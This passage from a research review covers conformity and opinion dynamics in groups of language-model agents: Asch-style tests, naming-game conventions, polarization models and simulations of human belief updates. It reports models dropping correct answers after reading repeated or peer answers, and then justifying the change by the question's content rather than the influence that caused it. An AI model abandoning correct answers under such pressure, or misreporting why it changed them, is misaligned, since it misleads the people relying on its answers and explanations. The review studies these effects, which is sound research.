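Most of the effect occurs even when the repeated answer is not attributed to anyone. Attributing it to numbered people lowered the rate, while attributing it to a panel of experts raised the rate by 12.9 points. The retrieved reference raised the rate as much as the experts did, although it involved no person. Hu and Qu conclude that models treat the repeated answer as evidence and give it more weight when it seems to come from a reliable source. This makes most of the effect informational rather than normative in Deutsch and Gerard's terms.

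One could object that models may treat a line with no stated speaker as coming from the user who sent the message, in which case the experiment would be measuring sycophancy. Hu and Qu's best answer is that the effect persisted (67.7%) when they presented the lines as part of a corrupted log file, which is unlikely to express the user's opinion. In a separate test on two of the models, labelling the lines as an unrelated random string lowered the rate to 52.0%, against 85% to 99% for every other label. The models therefore still gave up about half their correct answers because of text they had been told was irrelevant.

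Only part of the 66.5% is movement towards the asserted answer. When the six lines asserted the correct option, models that had already chosen it still abandoned it 25.7% of the time, so some of the effect is just disturbance from extra text in the prompt. With the answer options hidden, the lines with no named speaker flipped 75.4% of correct answers, but a request to double-check alone flipped about 49%.

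Repeated statements can also sway a model as a group of speakers would, even when no speaker is named. In a smaller test, one unattributed line flipped 91.6% of answers and one named speaker flipped 51.3%. With six lines or six speakers, the rates were 74.7% and 62.7%. If several agents repeat the same mistaken document, a model that reads their answers may give them as much weight as several independent opinions. The models' explanations are little help in detecting this. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify answers they had changed after reading the unattributed lines, 95% of the justifications were based on the content of the question, and only 1.4% mentioned having reconsidered.

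### Why 13.3% and 66.5% are not comparable

Comparing the two headline figures does not show that peers make models more resistant, because the experiments differ in too many ways. Hu and Qu used smaller models, and their inserted lines pushed the wrong option that the model itself had rated most probable, whereas Soffer and colleagues fixed the peers' wrong answer in advance. Both studies calculate rates over the questions that a model first got right, but the questions are different. Hu and Qu also count any change away from the correct answer, while Soffer and colleagues count only a change to the majority's answer.

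Three models appear in both studies, which allows a rough check on how much each difference between the studies matters. In Hu and Qu's test, with numbered people as the source (the closest match to Soffer and colleagues' "participants"), Gemma 2 9B abandoned 48.5% of its correct answers, Qwen2.5 7B 60.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 77.8%. None of the three exceeded 16.9% in Soffer and colleagues' test, so model size can't be the main reason for the gap. When Hu and Qu used a random wrong option, the average for numbered people fell from 57.4% to 48.7%, so the choice of wrong answer explains perhaps nine points. The counting rule explains little, since only 4.4% of the answers in Soffer and colleagues' data were some other wrong option.

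Two details of the prompts may explain some of the remaining gap of around 30 points, though nobody has tested this by varying them. Hu and Qu showed the models their first answer and asked them to answer again, which may have hinted that something was wrong with it. Soffer and colleagues started a fresh conversation and told the model to be "precise and confident".

### Frontier models

Both studies used older models with downloadable weights. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, from October 2026, tested six current ones: two versions of GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. It asked each model the same question a hundred times without the model remembering earlier attempts, which is impossible with people.

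Each model first completed ten sentences 100 times each, filling in a blank such as the one in "______ destruction of the rainforest". The researchers recorded its favourite word for each sentence and any others it used at least 5% of the time. A second language model supplied words that the tested model had never used, at three distances in meaning from the favourite. The tested model then chose between two of these words, with two filler options, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. Conformity is the change in that word's share of the model's choices. For example, a model that picked the word 10 times in 100 alone and 59 times in 100 after reading the others' answers would show a shift of 49 percentage points.

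When the model already used both words, the average shift was 22 points with one other participant and 49 points with ten. Almost all of this increase came from the first five participants. With ten participants, the shift away from the model's favourite word was 30 points towards unused words close to it in meaning, 24 points towards words at a medium distance and zero towards words far from it. The size of the shift varied widely between models. For words the model already used, ten participants moved Claude Opus 5.5 by 33 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 73.

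The far words are the nearest equivalent of Asch's obviously wrong line, and no frontier model moved towards them by more than 2 points. Peer answers seem to sway a model between options it already rates as plausible, as informational influence would predict. But the sentences have no single correct answer, and a model that follows the group to a synonym gives no worse an answer. The test covers ten sentences in one style, so it can't show how often these models would abandon a correct answer to a difficult factual question.

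### Does a bigger model conform less?

Studies disagree about whether larger models conform less. In Soffer and colleagues' data, larger models solved more questions alone, and conformity exceeded 20% in only two of 36 combinations of a task with a model of at least 27 billion parameters. But without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between a model's size and its average conformity was not significant. Weng and colleagues found that independence, meaning resistance to the group, rose from 19.6% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 57.6% in the 72-billion version. Hu and Qu found the opposite within a later Qwen family, where the lines without a speaker flipped 62.1% of correct answers in the smallest of three models and 91.8% in the largest. The largest of those three had 7 billion parameters, so the two results cover different size ranges.

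Weng and colleagues also found that conformity depended on the size of the majority and how long the model had interacted with it. Giving the model a more developed persona, or having it reflect on its answer, reduced conformity.

The effect of model size is no clearer in live discussion. Lin and colleagues ran their forum debate 25 times for each of 12 models. Most models without specialised reasoning had conformity rates between 10% and 20% whatever their size, and GPT-4o had the highest rate, 19.45%. The abstract reports that smaller models conform more, but these results don't support that, and the paper's conclusion accepts that size has no consistent effect. Reasoning models conformed less, with OpenAI's o1-mini at 3.13%, which agrees with the effect of step-by-step reasoning in Soffer and colleagues' quizzes. The rates also depend on the personas. One agent, for instance, was instructed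 to support the proposal until it met strong counterarguments, so some of the measured resistance comes from the instructions.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated everyday social settings and found much higher conformity rates, which again did not rise or fall consistently with model ability. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model tested, conformed least, at 64%. The much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 79% and Llama 3.3 70B reached 92%. Rates also varied by setting, with every model above 84% in workplace scenarios but a range in education from 49% for GPT-4o-mini to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper attributes the differences to how developers trained the models, which is plausible, but comparing finished models can't establish it.

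### The naming game

In all these experiments, either a majority view exists before the model answers or one can form around opinions that the personas supply. The naming game starts with neither. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli and others developed its standard form to explain how a population without a leader could come to share a word. Ashery and colleagues adapted it to language models. As described earlier, agents met in random pairs, each gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and each remembered five encounters. In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. For closer analysis, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M.

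No reward depends on the whole population agreeing, and the prompt does not mention a population. It describes only repeated rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", although the program keeps changing which agent is Player 2.

Two encounters are enough to see the mechanism. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time and Q 49.2%, so it had no detectable preference. Its choice in the second encounter depended almost completely on the first:

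| First encounter | Chance of choosing M next | Chance of choosing Q next |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q, partner played M (−50) | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Played M, partner played Q (−50) | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Both played Q (+100) | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Both played M (+100) | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The agent repeats its letter after a success and switches to its partner's letter after a failure. Suppose that agent A plays Q against B's M and both lose 50, while C and D both play M and gain 100 each. The program then pairs A with C and B with D. A has just failed with Q against M, and C has just succeeded with M, so they match on M with a probability of about 94% (0.951 × 0.990). A match would bring A to 50 points and C to 200. B has switched to Q and D stays with M, so their letters differ about 98.5% of the time. When they differ, B drops to −100 and D to 50.

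Three of the four players now use M. If the program had paired A with B again, both would have switched letters, and they would most likely have failed to match again. Changing partners lets a letter that is slightly ahead spread.

In the full game with ten letters, populations of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, agreed on one letter by the 15th round. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

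### Preferences that no single agent has

Some letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. When the researchers tested agents individually, two of the four models showed no significant preference among the ten letters. With only Q and M to choose from, none of the four models showed a significant individual preference, yet their populations still favoured M. Ashery and colleagues call this population-level preference collective bias.

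For Llama 3.1, the bias toward M begins in the third encounter. An agent that has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chooses M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the reverse history, Q against M and then M against Q, chooses Q only 45.1% of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the labels made no difference. Averaged over all likely histories, the chance of choosing M in the third encounter is 56.3%. Each success with M then makes M more common in other agents' memories, so this modest bias grows into a consensus. A version of the model without instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, showed a strong bias as early as the second encounter, so instruction training is not the cause.

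A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words such as "her" and "his". To simulate large populations, the researchers recorded once how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate agents without calling the model again. Populations of Qwen and Phi models settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although the models had nearly the same individual tendencies. Group size could also reverse the outcome. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For a given model and word pair, all populations above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words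 and around ten thousand for another.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also asked how many dissenters it takes to change a settled convention. They started with populations in which every agent remembered only successful uses of one letter, then added agents that always played the other letter. Below some threshold of dissenters the population stayed mixed, and above it the whole population switched.

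In a human experiment with the same structure, dissenters had to make up 25% of the group to overturn a convention. Among the models, this threshold ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, about one of the 48 agents used for that model, to 67% for Llama 2, where the dissenters were a majority. The collective bias explains part of this range, because it takes more dissenters to displace the favoured letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any dissenters.

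*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar spread in a naming game. Two models switched when 20% of agents were committed dissenters, five needed 30% or more, and two never switched at any share tested. Two others formed no convention in the first place. The models that formed one did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical naming game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions. Groups of language-model agents can therefore have a tipping point, as human groups do, but its location depends on the model. A simulation that tipped at 25% would be weak evidence that its agents resemble a human group.

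### Emergence or recall

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that these experiments were not designed to reveal where a model's norms come from. One possible source is the scientific literature on the naming game, which is very likely in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that agents would produce the same result whether they worked out a convention or repeated what they had read about conventions.

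To see whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed its rules to 14 of them, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code has agents keep only the last matched word after a success, which makes them likely to repeat it. They think models would still recognise the game's structure if it were disguised with strange symbols. A truly new game might avoid this problem, but researchers would then need a new model of human behaviour worth testing.

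The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). On the second complaint, they reply that keeping the matched word is part of the standard game, and that the interesting question is how pairs that have matched on different words come to agree. On recall, they asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and every model always answered one opponent. A model that predicts convergence is therefore predicting that two players will keep the first word they match on. If agents did that in a population, pairs would stay stuck on different words and the population would not reach general agreement.

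They also point to results that a memorised script would not produce. A model replaying a known ending would ignore a committed minority, but the populations switched. The literature gives no reason for M to beat Q, or for Llama 3.1 to drop one agreed letter for another unprompted. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that memorisation is a risk in general. They report that in informal tests of the ultimatum game, a bargaining game with a well-known human result, most models cited the published research as the basis for their choices.

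The reply is convincing about collective bias, which the models are unlikely to have read about, but less convincing about convergence and tipping points. A model can produce both without having memorised the naming game, by following the rule in the table above: repeat a success, and copy the partner after a failure. The models' answers to Barrie and Törnberg's questions show that they know the first half of that rule. A population following the rule will converge, and a large enough minority that refuses to change will make the rest switch. The switch therefore rules out a fixed script, but the models could still be using a learned strategy. The agreement still comes from the interaction, since no agent knows there is a population to agree with. The experiment can't show that people reach conventions for the same reason. Barrie and Törnberg note that prior knowledge can affect people's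 behaviour too, as economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

### The rerun

Downes and colleagues rebuilt the two-letter game and found that addressing the model as the player instead of as an outside observer raised the share of runs ending on M from 0.35 in the baseline to 1.00. They also tested whether an agent's individual choices predict what the population does, and under both wordings those choices pointed to the wrong letter. Before running any populations, they gave the model seven constructed memories, 300 times for each version of the game, and compared the two mirror-image histories that Ashery and colleagues had used to explain collective bias. In the baseline, the agent with the M-leaning history chose M 20 percentage points more often than its mirror image chose Q, which should have favoured M, but about two-thirds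 of the populations ended on Q. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, the difference was 24 points in favour of Q, but all 20 populations ended on M.

The baseline mismatch may be due to chance, because 7 runs out of 20 is compatible with a fair coin, as are the results of all the other outside-observer versions. The first-person result is not compatible with a fair coin, since its 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00. The comparison covers only two of the many histories an agent can remember over five encounters, so it may miss the ones that decide the outcome. The new model also leaned towards M before it had any memory, choosing it 68% of the time in the baseline, whereas the agents in the original two-letter game started out neutral. The rerun therefore tests how sensitive such a game is to its wording, but it does not show whether Ashery and colleagues' own populations would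 have changed in the same way.

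## Opinion dynamics and polarization

Agents in the naming game have no reason to prefer one letter to another and gain only by matching. When agents discuss gun control or vaccines, however, they start from different positions and gain nothing by agreeing. The group may reach consensus, split into camps or stay as divided as it was. Researchers described these outcomes with formulas decades before language models existed, and they now use the same formulas to analyse discussions between language-model agents.

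### The classical models

Classical models represent an opinion as a number, here from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour). The symbol z_i(t) denotes the opinion of agent i in round t.

In Morris DeGroot's model of 1974, each agent repeatedly averages the opinions it hears, including its own:

z_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij · z_j(t)

Agent i gives agent j's opinion the weight w_ij, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If influence can travel from every agent to every other, and at least one agent gives some weight to itself, the group always reaches consensus. The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, with the most central agents in the network counting most.

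The Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990 adds stubbornness, a pull of strength s towards the agent's first opinion:

z_i(t+1) = (1 − s) · Σ_j w_ij · z_j(t) + s · z_i(0)

In the bounded confidence model that Guillaume Deffuant and others published in 2000, an agent listens only to people whose opinions are close enough to its own. When agents i and j meet, i moves a fraction μ of the way towards j if their opinions differ by no more than a threshold ε, and otherwise stays put:

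z_i(t+1) = z_i(t) + μ · [z_j(t) − z_i(t)], if |z_i(t) − z_j(t)| ≤ ε

Suppose agents A, B and C start at −1, 0.2 and 0.8, and each gives half its weight to itself and a quarter to each of the others. In the DeGroot model, A moves to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.25. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model with s = 0.4, A moves only to 0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.55. In the bounded confidence model with ε = 0.8 and μ = 0.5, A is too far from B and C to be influenced, while B and C meet halfway at 0.5.

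| Model | A after one update | B | C | Where the group ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | All at 0 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | −0.55 | 0.11 | 0.44 | −0.47, 0.09 and 0.38 |
| Bounded confidence | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Two camps, at −1 and 0.5 |

In all three models, each new opinion is an average of earlier ones, so no agent can go beyond the most extreme starting opinions, here −1 and 0.8. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) uses this limit as a test. If language-model agents go beyond it, something other than averaging must be moving them.

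### Ten agents and fifteen settled questions

Chuang and colleagues carried out the founding study of opinion dynamics with language models in 2023. Ten GPT-3.5 agents with different personas started with opinions spread evenly over a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent tweeted and another reacted, and a separate language model scored the reaction on the same scale.

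The 15 topics came from science, history and common sense, and each had a known answer. The researchers tested every topic with a true framing ("global warming is a real phenomenon") and a false one (global warming is a government conspiracy). They also told the agents to rely only on what they heard in the simulation. Without this restriction, agents made up outside information, such as conversations with imaginary friends, about 15% of the time.

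Two numbers describe the final state. Bias is the mean of the ten opinions, and diversity is their standard deviation. If all ten agents end at −2, the bias is −2 and the diversity is 0. If they split evenly between the two ends of the scale, the bias is 0 and the diversity about 2.1. The groups started with a bias of 0 and a diversity of 1.49. With full-history memory, they ended as follows, averaged over the 15 topics:

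| Framing | Prompted confirmation bias | Bias | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Unless instructed otherwise, the agents drifted towards the accepted truth, including agents whose personas began by rejecting it. The drift was much stronger for false claims (−1.33) than for true ones (0.52, standard error 0.31). A pull towards the truth alone should be about equally strong in both cases, so the agents probably also had some general reluctance to agree. The wording may have contributed, since every claim began with "Theory XYZ claims that", which could make even a true statement sound doubtful.

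Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and discount the rest. The strong version of the prompt told agents that they would "completely dismiss" information that contradicted their beliefs. Under the false framing, this raised diversity from 0.60 to 1.24, still below the starting value of 1.49. Chuang and colleagues point out that older rule-based models also fragment when their agents have this bias. Here, though, the instruction mostly stopped agents from abandoning the opinions they had been given, with little sign that it pushed them further apart. Diversity clearly exceeded its starting value only under the true framing with summarised memory, where it reached 1.65.

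### Questions without a correct answer

A pull towards the truth can't shape opinions on a question that has no correct answer. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), 18 agents without personas decided whether "Thing A" should get full, partial or no funding. Random pairs exchanged views for 90 rounds. When Llama 3 agents could answer freely and started evenly divided, 97% ended up favouring partial funding. Even when half started out favouring full funding and half favouring none, 82% ended up favouring partial funding. They often justified this as a willingness to compromise. When Mistral agents started evenly divided, 91% ended up in the no-funding group, mostly because they declined to name an amount.

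When agents had to choose one of the three options instead of writing freely, most groups became unanimous, usually on partial funding. The preference for a midpoint could also override ethical objections. When Llama 3 agents began evenly divided and answered freely about funding "destructive bombs", 66% still ended up favouring partial funding.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested DeGroot's formula directly. Twenty Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a fixed network discussed a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds. The researchers prompted "self-confident" agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents to give it 60%. They told both types to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. A second model scored every message, and the researchers rescaled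 the scores to between 0 and 1.

The agents usually reached consensus, as DeGroot's formula predicts. The standard deviation of their opinions averaged 0.083 at the end, compared with about 0.4 at the start of the Bitcoin discussions. But the formula predicted whether they would settle on "for", "neutral" or "against" only 32% of the time, about the same as guessing (33%). Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. On veganism, groups leaned in favour instead.

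The DeGroot model did predict how fast the agents converged. In theory, the number of rounds in which disagreement halves is ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|), where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. Its size is between 0 and 1, and close to 1 when opinions spread slowly. For the three agents above it is 0.25, so their disagreement shrinks to a quarter in every round. At 0.9, halving takes 6.6 rounds. The measured times closely matched the formula. Some of the match may come from the agents following instructions, because the prompts stated the weights the formula uses. When the researchers left these percentages out of the prompt, the final disagreement doubled to 0.165.

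### A pull towards the model's own opinion

If groups agree on something other than the average of their starting opinions, the formula needs another term. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, add a fixed opinion b, the same for every agent, with its own weight c:

z_i(t+1) = a · Σ_j w_ij · z_j(t) + s · z_i(0) + c · b, with a + s + c = 1

For the same three agents, with a = 0.6, no stubbornness, c = 0.4 and b = 0.9, one update gives opinions of 0.21, 0.39 and 0.48. All three eventually reach 0.9, beyond where any of them started. Without stubbornness, the weight c affects only how fast this happens, so even a weak pull eventually takes the whole group to b.

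Probine and colleagues simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control on randomly generated networks. The agents ran on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. The researchers scored each post by how much closer it was in meaning to a text in favour than to a text against. They then fitted eight formulas, which differed in which components they included, to some of the runs and used them to predict others.

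The bias term improved the predictions by far the most, reducing the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. The reduction for Gemma 3 was in between, except on climate change, where the error rose slightly because the simpler formulas already fitted well. Adding stubbornness barely improved the predictions, and giving more weight to like-minded neighbours changed the error by a few percent at most. The fitted weight on an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04, which is surprising because the prompts repeatedly reminded agents of their assigned position.

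The balance between the bias and the neighbours' influence varied widely. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, an agent's next opinion was 67% its current opinion, 29% the bias b (0.85), 4% its first opinion and 0.4% its neighbours' opinions. With these weights, a group that started unanimously at −1 would settle at about +0.63. For Gemma 3 on the same topic, the neighbours' opinions had a weight of 16%, almost as much as the bias. For several combinations of model and topic, a formula with no social influence predicted best, so in some of these discussions the 30 agents may have drifted the same way with little influence on one another.

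The bias term describes the drift but does not identify its source. The drift could come from the model's training, but Probine and colleagues note that the prompts and the scoring method could also produce part of it. They tested the predictions on only eight sets of starting conditions for each combination of model and topic.

Pokharel and Dantu found a similar pull in a much smaller setting. Three agents in a ring diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their probabilities over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease often rose above the highest value that any agent had started with, which averaging can't produce. Pokharel and Dantu therefore modelled each agent as having a hidden "anchor", an unstated belief that keeps attracting it. For Llama, this model explained 44% of the variation in opinion changes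 in runs not used to fit it, against about 5% for the classical formulas. It did no better than those formulas for Qwen3 32B, and much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The pull was about equally strong in all three language models, but Llama's anchors lay far from its first answers and the others' lay close.

### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

The fitted formulas treat each agent's pull towards b as fixed, and for some models it is strong. A group can also agree on something that each member prefers only slightly. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with an equation from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to align. Suppose that agents choose between two options, coded −1 and +1, and let m be the average choice:

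m(t+1) = tanh[(J · m(t) + h) / T]

Here J is how strongly agents conform to the others, h is each agent's own preference, and T is the temperature, which sets the randomness. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When J/T is greater than 1, conformity outweighs randomness and a tiny preference grows. With J = 1, h = 0.05 and T = 0.5, the average opinion of an evenly divided group moves to 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95 in five rounds and settles at about 0.97, with 98% of agents choosing the same option. At T = 2 it settles at 0.05, close to an even split.

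Okawa saw the same pattern in realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended stock portfolios over seven rounds. At low temperatures, their initial preference for American companies became a consensus within one or two rounds and the portfolios performed worse. At higher temperatures, the preference did not become a consensus. Mixed groups of three, made up of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 agents, also reached weaker consensus on a choice between two options than groups of three identical agents. The equation fits these cases well partly because the agents could see one another's choices and had few options. It does not describe what happens when an argument changes an agent's mind.

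Most of these experiments have no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the drift the discussion causes. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Groups of 25 agents, each group running on one of three small models, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or national politics for ten rounds. Each group had a matching control, in which the same agents started with the same first statements but then read only their own previous text.

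The variance in the solo agents' opinions fell by 44% on average, almost all of it between the first and second rounds. In the groups it fell by 70% to 86%, depending on the network, and the groups ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 comparisons. So much of the agreement in such simulations comes from the model rewriting its own opinion, and discussion adds to it.

The groups became more extreme as they converged, but hardly any split into opposing camps. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (strongest), the average strength of opinion began at 0.70, then fell to 0.60 among the solo agents and rose to 0.78 in the groups. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended up on the same side. Only two runs finished with at least seven agents holding firm views on each side. Fadel and colleagues also tried three prompting strategies for preserving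 disagreement, such as showing arguments in both orders and telling agents that the number of arguments is not a reason. The strategies mostly delayed the loss of half the variance by about one round.

### Camps and echo chambers

Other simulations do produce opposing camps. In the study by Piao and colleagues, thousands of ChatGPT agents talked about party allegiance, gun control or abortion. Each agent gave reasons for its current opinion, chose whether to contact an acquaintance or a random stranger, and wrote a message to persuade that agent. Recipients updated their opinions after reading their contacts' messages.

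Neutral agents were the largest group at the start, at 40%. Their share fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, as agents moved into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. Contact within camps more than doubled, and by the end between 48.5% and 88.3% of interactions were between agents with similar opinions. Among like-minded agents, those whose contacts were more radical became more radical themselves, which is known as the echo chamber effect. Meeting opponents did not reliably moderate agents' opinions and sometimes made them more extreme, which researchers call a backfire effect.

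Piao and colleagues traced the early left lean of these camps to single updates. They paired agents that already shared an opinion, so neither had a reason to change it. Some right-leaning agents still switched to the left after one exchange, but no left-leaning agents switched to the right. One neutral agent wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. The consistency check that later balanced the camps, in which agents rewrote statements that didn't fit their opinions, reduced such lapses by 9% to 52%, depending on the issue. The check also makes it harder for an agent to change its mind, so it could help keep the camps apart. It can't have created them, because they also formed without it.

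Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed and let each of 50 GPT-4o-mini agents see only neighbours whose opinions were within two points of its own on a scale from −2 to +2, to imitate a feed that recommends agreeable content. The table shows the change in polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, over 30 simulated days.

| Network | Friedkin–Johnsen | Bounded confidence | Language-model agents |
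|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | −0.240 | −0.219 | +0.584 |
| Scale-free | −0.227 | +0.238 | +0.584 |
| Random | −0.221 | +0.002 | +0.936 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that language-model agents simulate real polarization more accurately than the formulas do. Their comparison includes no human data, so it shows only that the agents polarized more. Polarization rose most in the random network. Wang and colleagues describe this network as resisting echo chambers, because agents in it came to disagree more with their neighbours, while agents in the small-world and scale-free networks came to disagree less. Polarization and echo chambers are therefore separate outcomes, and a group can have one without much of the other.

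Sarangi and colleagues repeated this experiment on the current version of the model, averaging five runs. Their numbers differed from the published ones, but the trends were similar. Running the original code gave the same result, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Jiang, Teng and colleagues found echo chambers without strong polarization in *Agent-based Modeling* (2026). They placed language-model agents in the same network as Friedkin–Johnsen agents, which update their opinions by formula, and took starting opinions from 5,199 Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. After every round, each agent linked to the five others whose stated opinions were closest to its own original opinion. This linking rule created echo chambers whatever the mix of agents. But populations of language-model agents were less polarized than populations of Friedkin–Johnsen agents,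 and Jiang and colleagues found that their opinions drew closer largely because agents gave up their own positions.

### Which settings give consensus and which give camps

The studies differ most in who reads whom and in whether anything in the design protects an agent's opinion.

| Study | Whose messages an agent reads | What protects its opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | One random agent at a time | Nothing | Near-consensus, mostly towards the truth |
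| Chuang and colleagues | One random agent at a time | Instruction to dismiss contrary information | Opinions about as spread out as at the start |
| Yazici and colleagues | Fixed neighbours | Instruction to give its own opinion 60% or 80% of the weight | Consensus that depends on the topic |
| Fadel and colleagues | Everyone, or fixed neighbours | Half the agents favour supporting information | Mostly or entirely one-sided |
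| Wang and colleagues | Fixed neighbours with similar opinions | The filter | Wider spread, with echo chambers in two of three networks |
| Piao and colleagues | Contacts the agents choose | Consistency check, in the second version | Two camps |
| Jiang and colleagues | The five closest in opinion | A reminder of its first statement | Echo chambers, little polarization |

Agents usually reach consensus when they hear from others regardless of those others' opinions. They split into camps mainly when they hear mostly from agents who agree with them. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, an early study from 2024, found that agents in echo chambers moved towards extreme positions.

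Selective contact is not a complete explanation, though. Jiang and colleagues' agents had it and still moved together, while Wang and colleagues report that echo chambers formed even without the feed. Changing the contacts does not easily undo existing camps either. Piao and colleagues found that altering the network of a highly polarized population reduced polarization only a little, and that encouraging agents to be open to diverse opinions worked better. Instructing agents to resist contrary views does not always preserve disagreement. A strongly worded instruction did so in Chuang and colleagues' study, but Fadel and colleagues gave a milder one to about half their agents, and the groups still moved to one side. The model matters too, since none of Fadel and colleagues' runs with Qwen agents ended in complete consensus. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent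 systems* found that the number of agents also matters. No study has varied all these factors separately on the same topics.

### One agent for each person

Whether these simulations resemble people depends on how an agent revises its opinion in a single step, after reading some messages. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* by matching each of 391 people with a simulated counterpart.

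The participants were representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree): that everyone should receive a universal basic income, that penalty shootouts are a good way to decide football matches, and that drugs like Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. Half saw a negated version of the statement. They then read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each set of comments leaned for the statement, leaned against it or was mostly neutral. Participants then rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This gave 1,173 updates, three per person.

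For each update, a language model received the same statement and comments, the person's first rating and familiarity with the topic, and a persona built from the person's demographic details and answers to a short Big Five questionnaire. It had to predict the second rating and the ranking. The researchers tested six models:

| Model | Average difference (person minus agent) | Average size of the error |
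|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The average difference measures whether a model leans to one side, and only Llama's was statistically significant after correction for testing six models. GPT-5 Mini had almost no lean because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but it missed individual people's ratings by an average of 0.82 points on a scale four points long. A simulation can therefore match the average opinion of a population while getting most of its members wrong. Averaging over topics hid further errors because differences on some topics cancelled those on others.

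All six models also produced a different distribution of opinions from the human one, overusing the neutral position and mostly underusing the extremes. The models changed opinion more often than people, who frequently kept their first rating, but people who did change moved further. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models may treat a prompt that mentions a possible change as a request to make one, though they did not test this.

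Some models responded to the wording of a statement in ways that people did not. Gemini agents lowered their support by 0.54 points after reading that everyone should receive a basic income, but by only 0.05 after reading the opposite claim. Human participants shifted by 0.43 and 0.36 points respectively, a difference that was not significant.

The models' rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings (between −0.04 and 0.02). The participants also disagreed strongly with each other about which comments were convincing, which weakens this result as evidence against the models. It may be impossible to predict an individual's ranking from a short profile.

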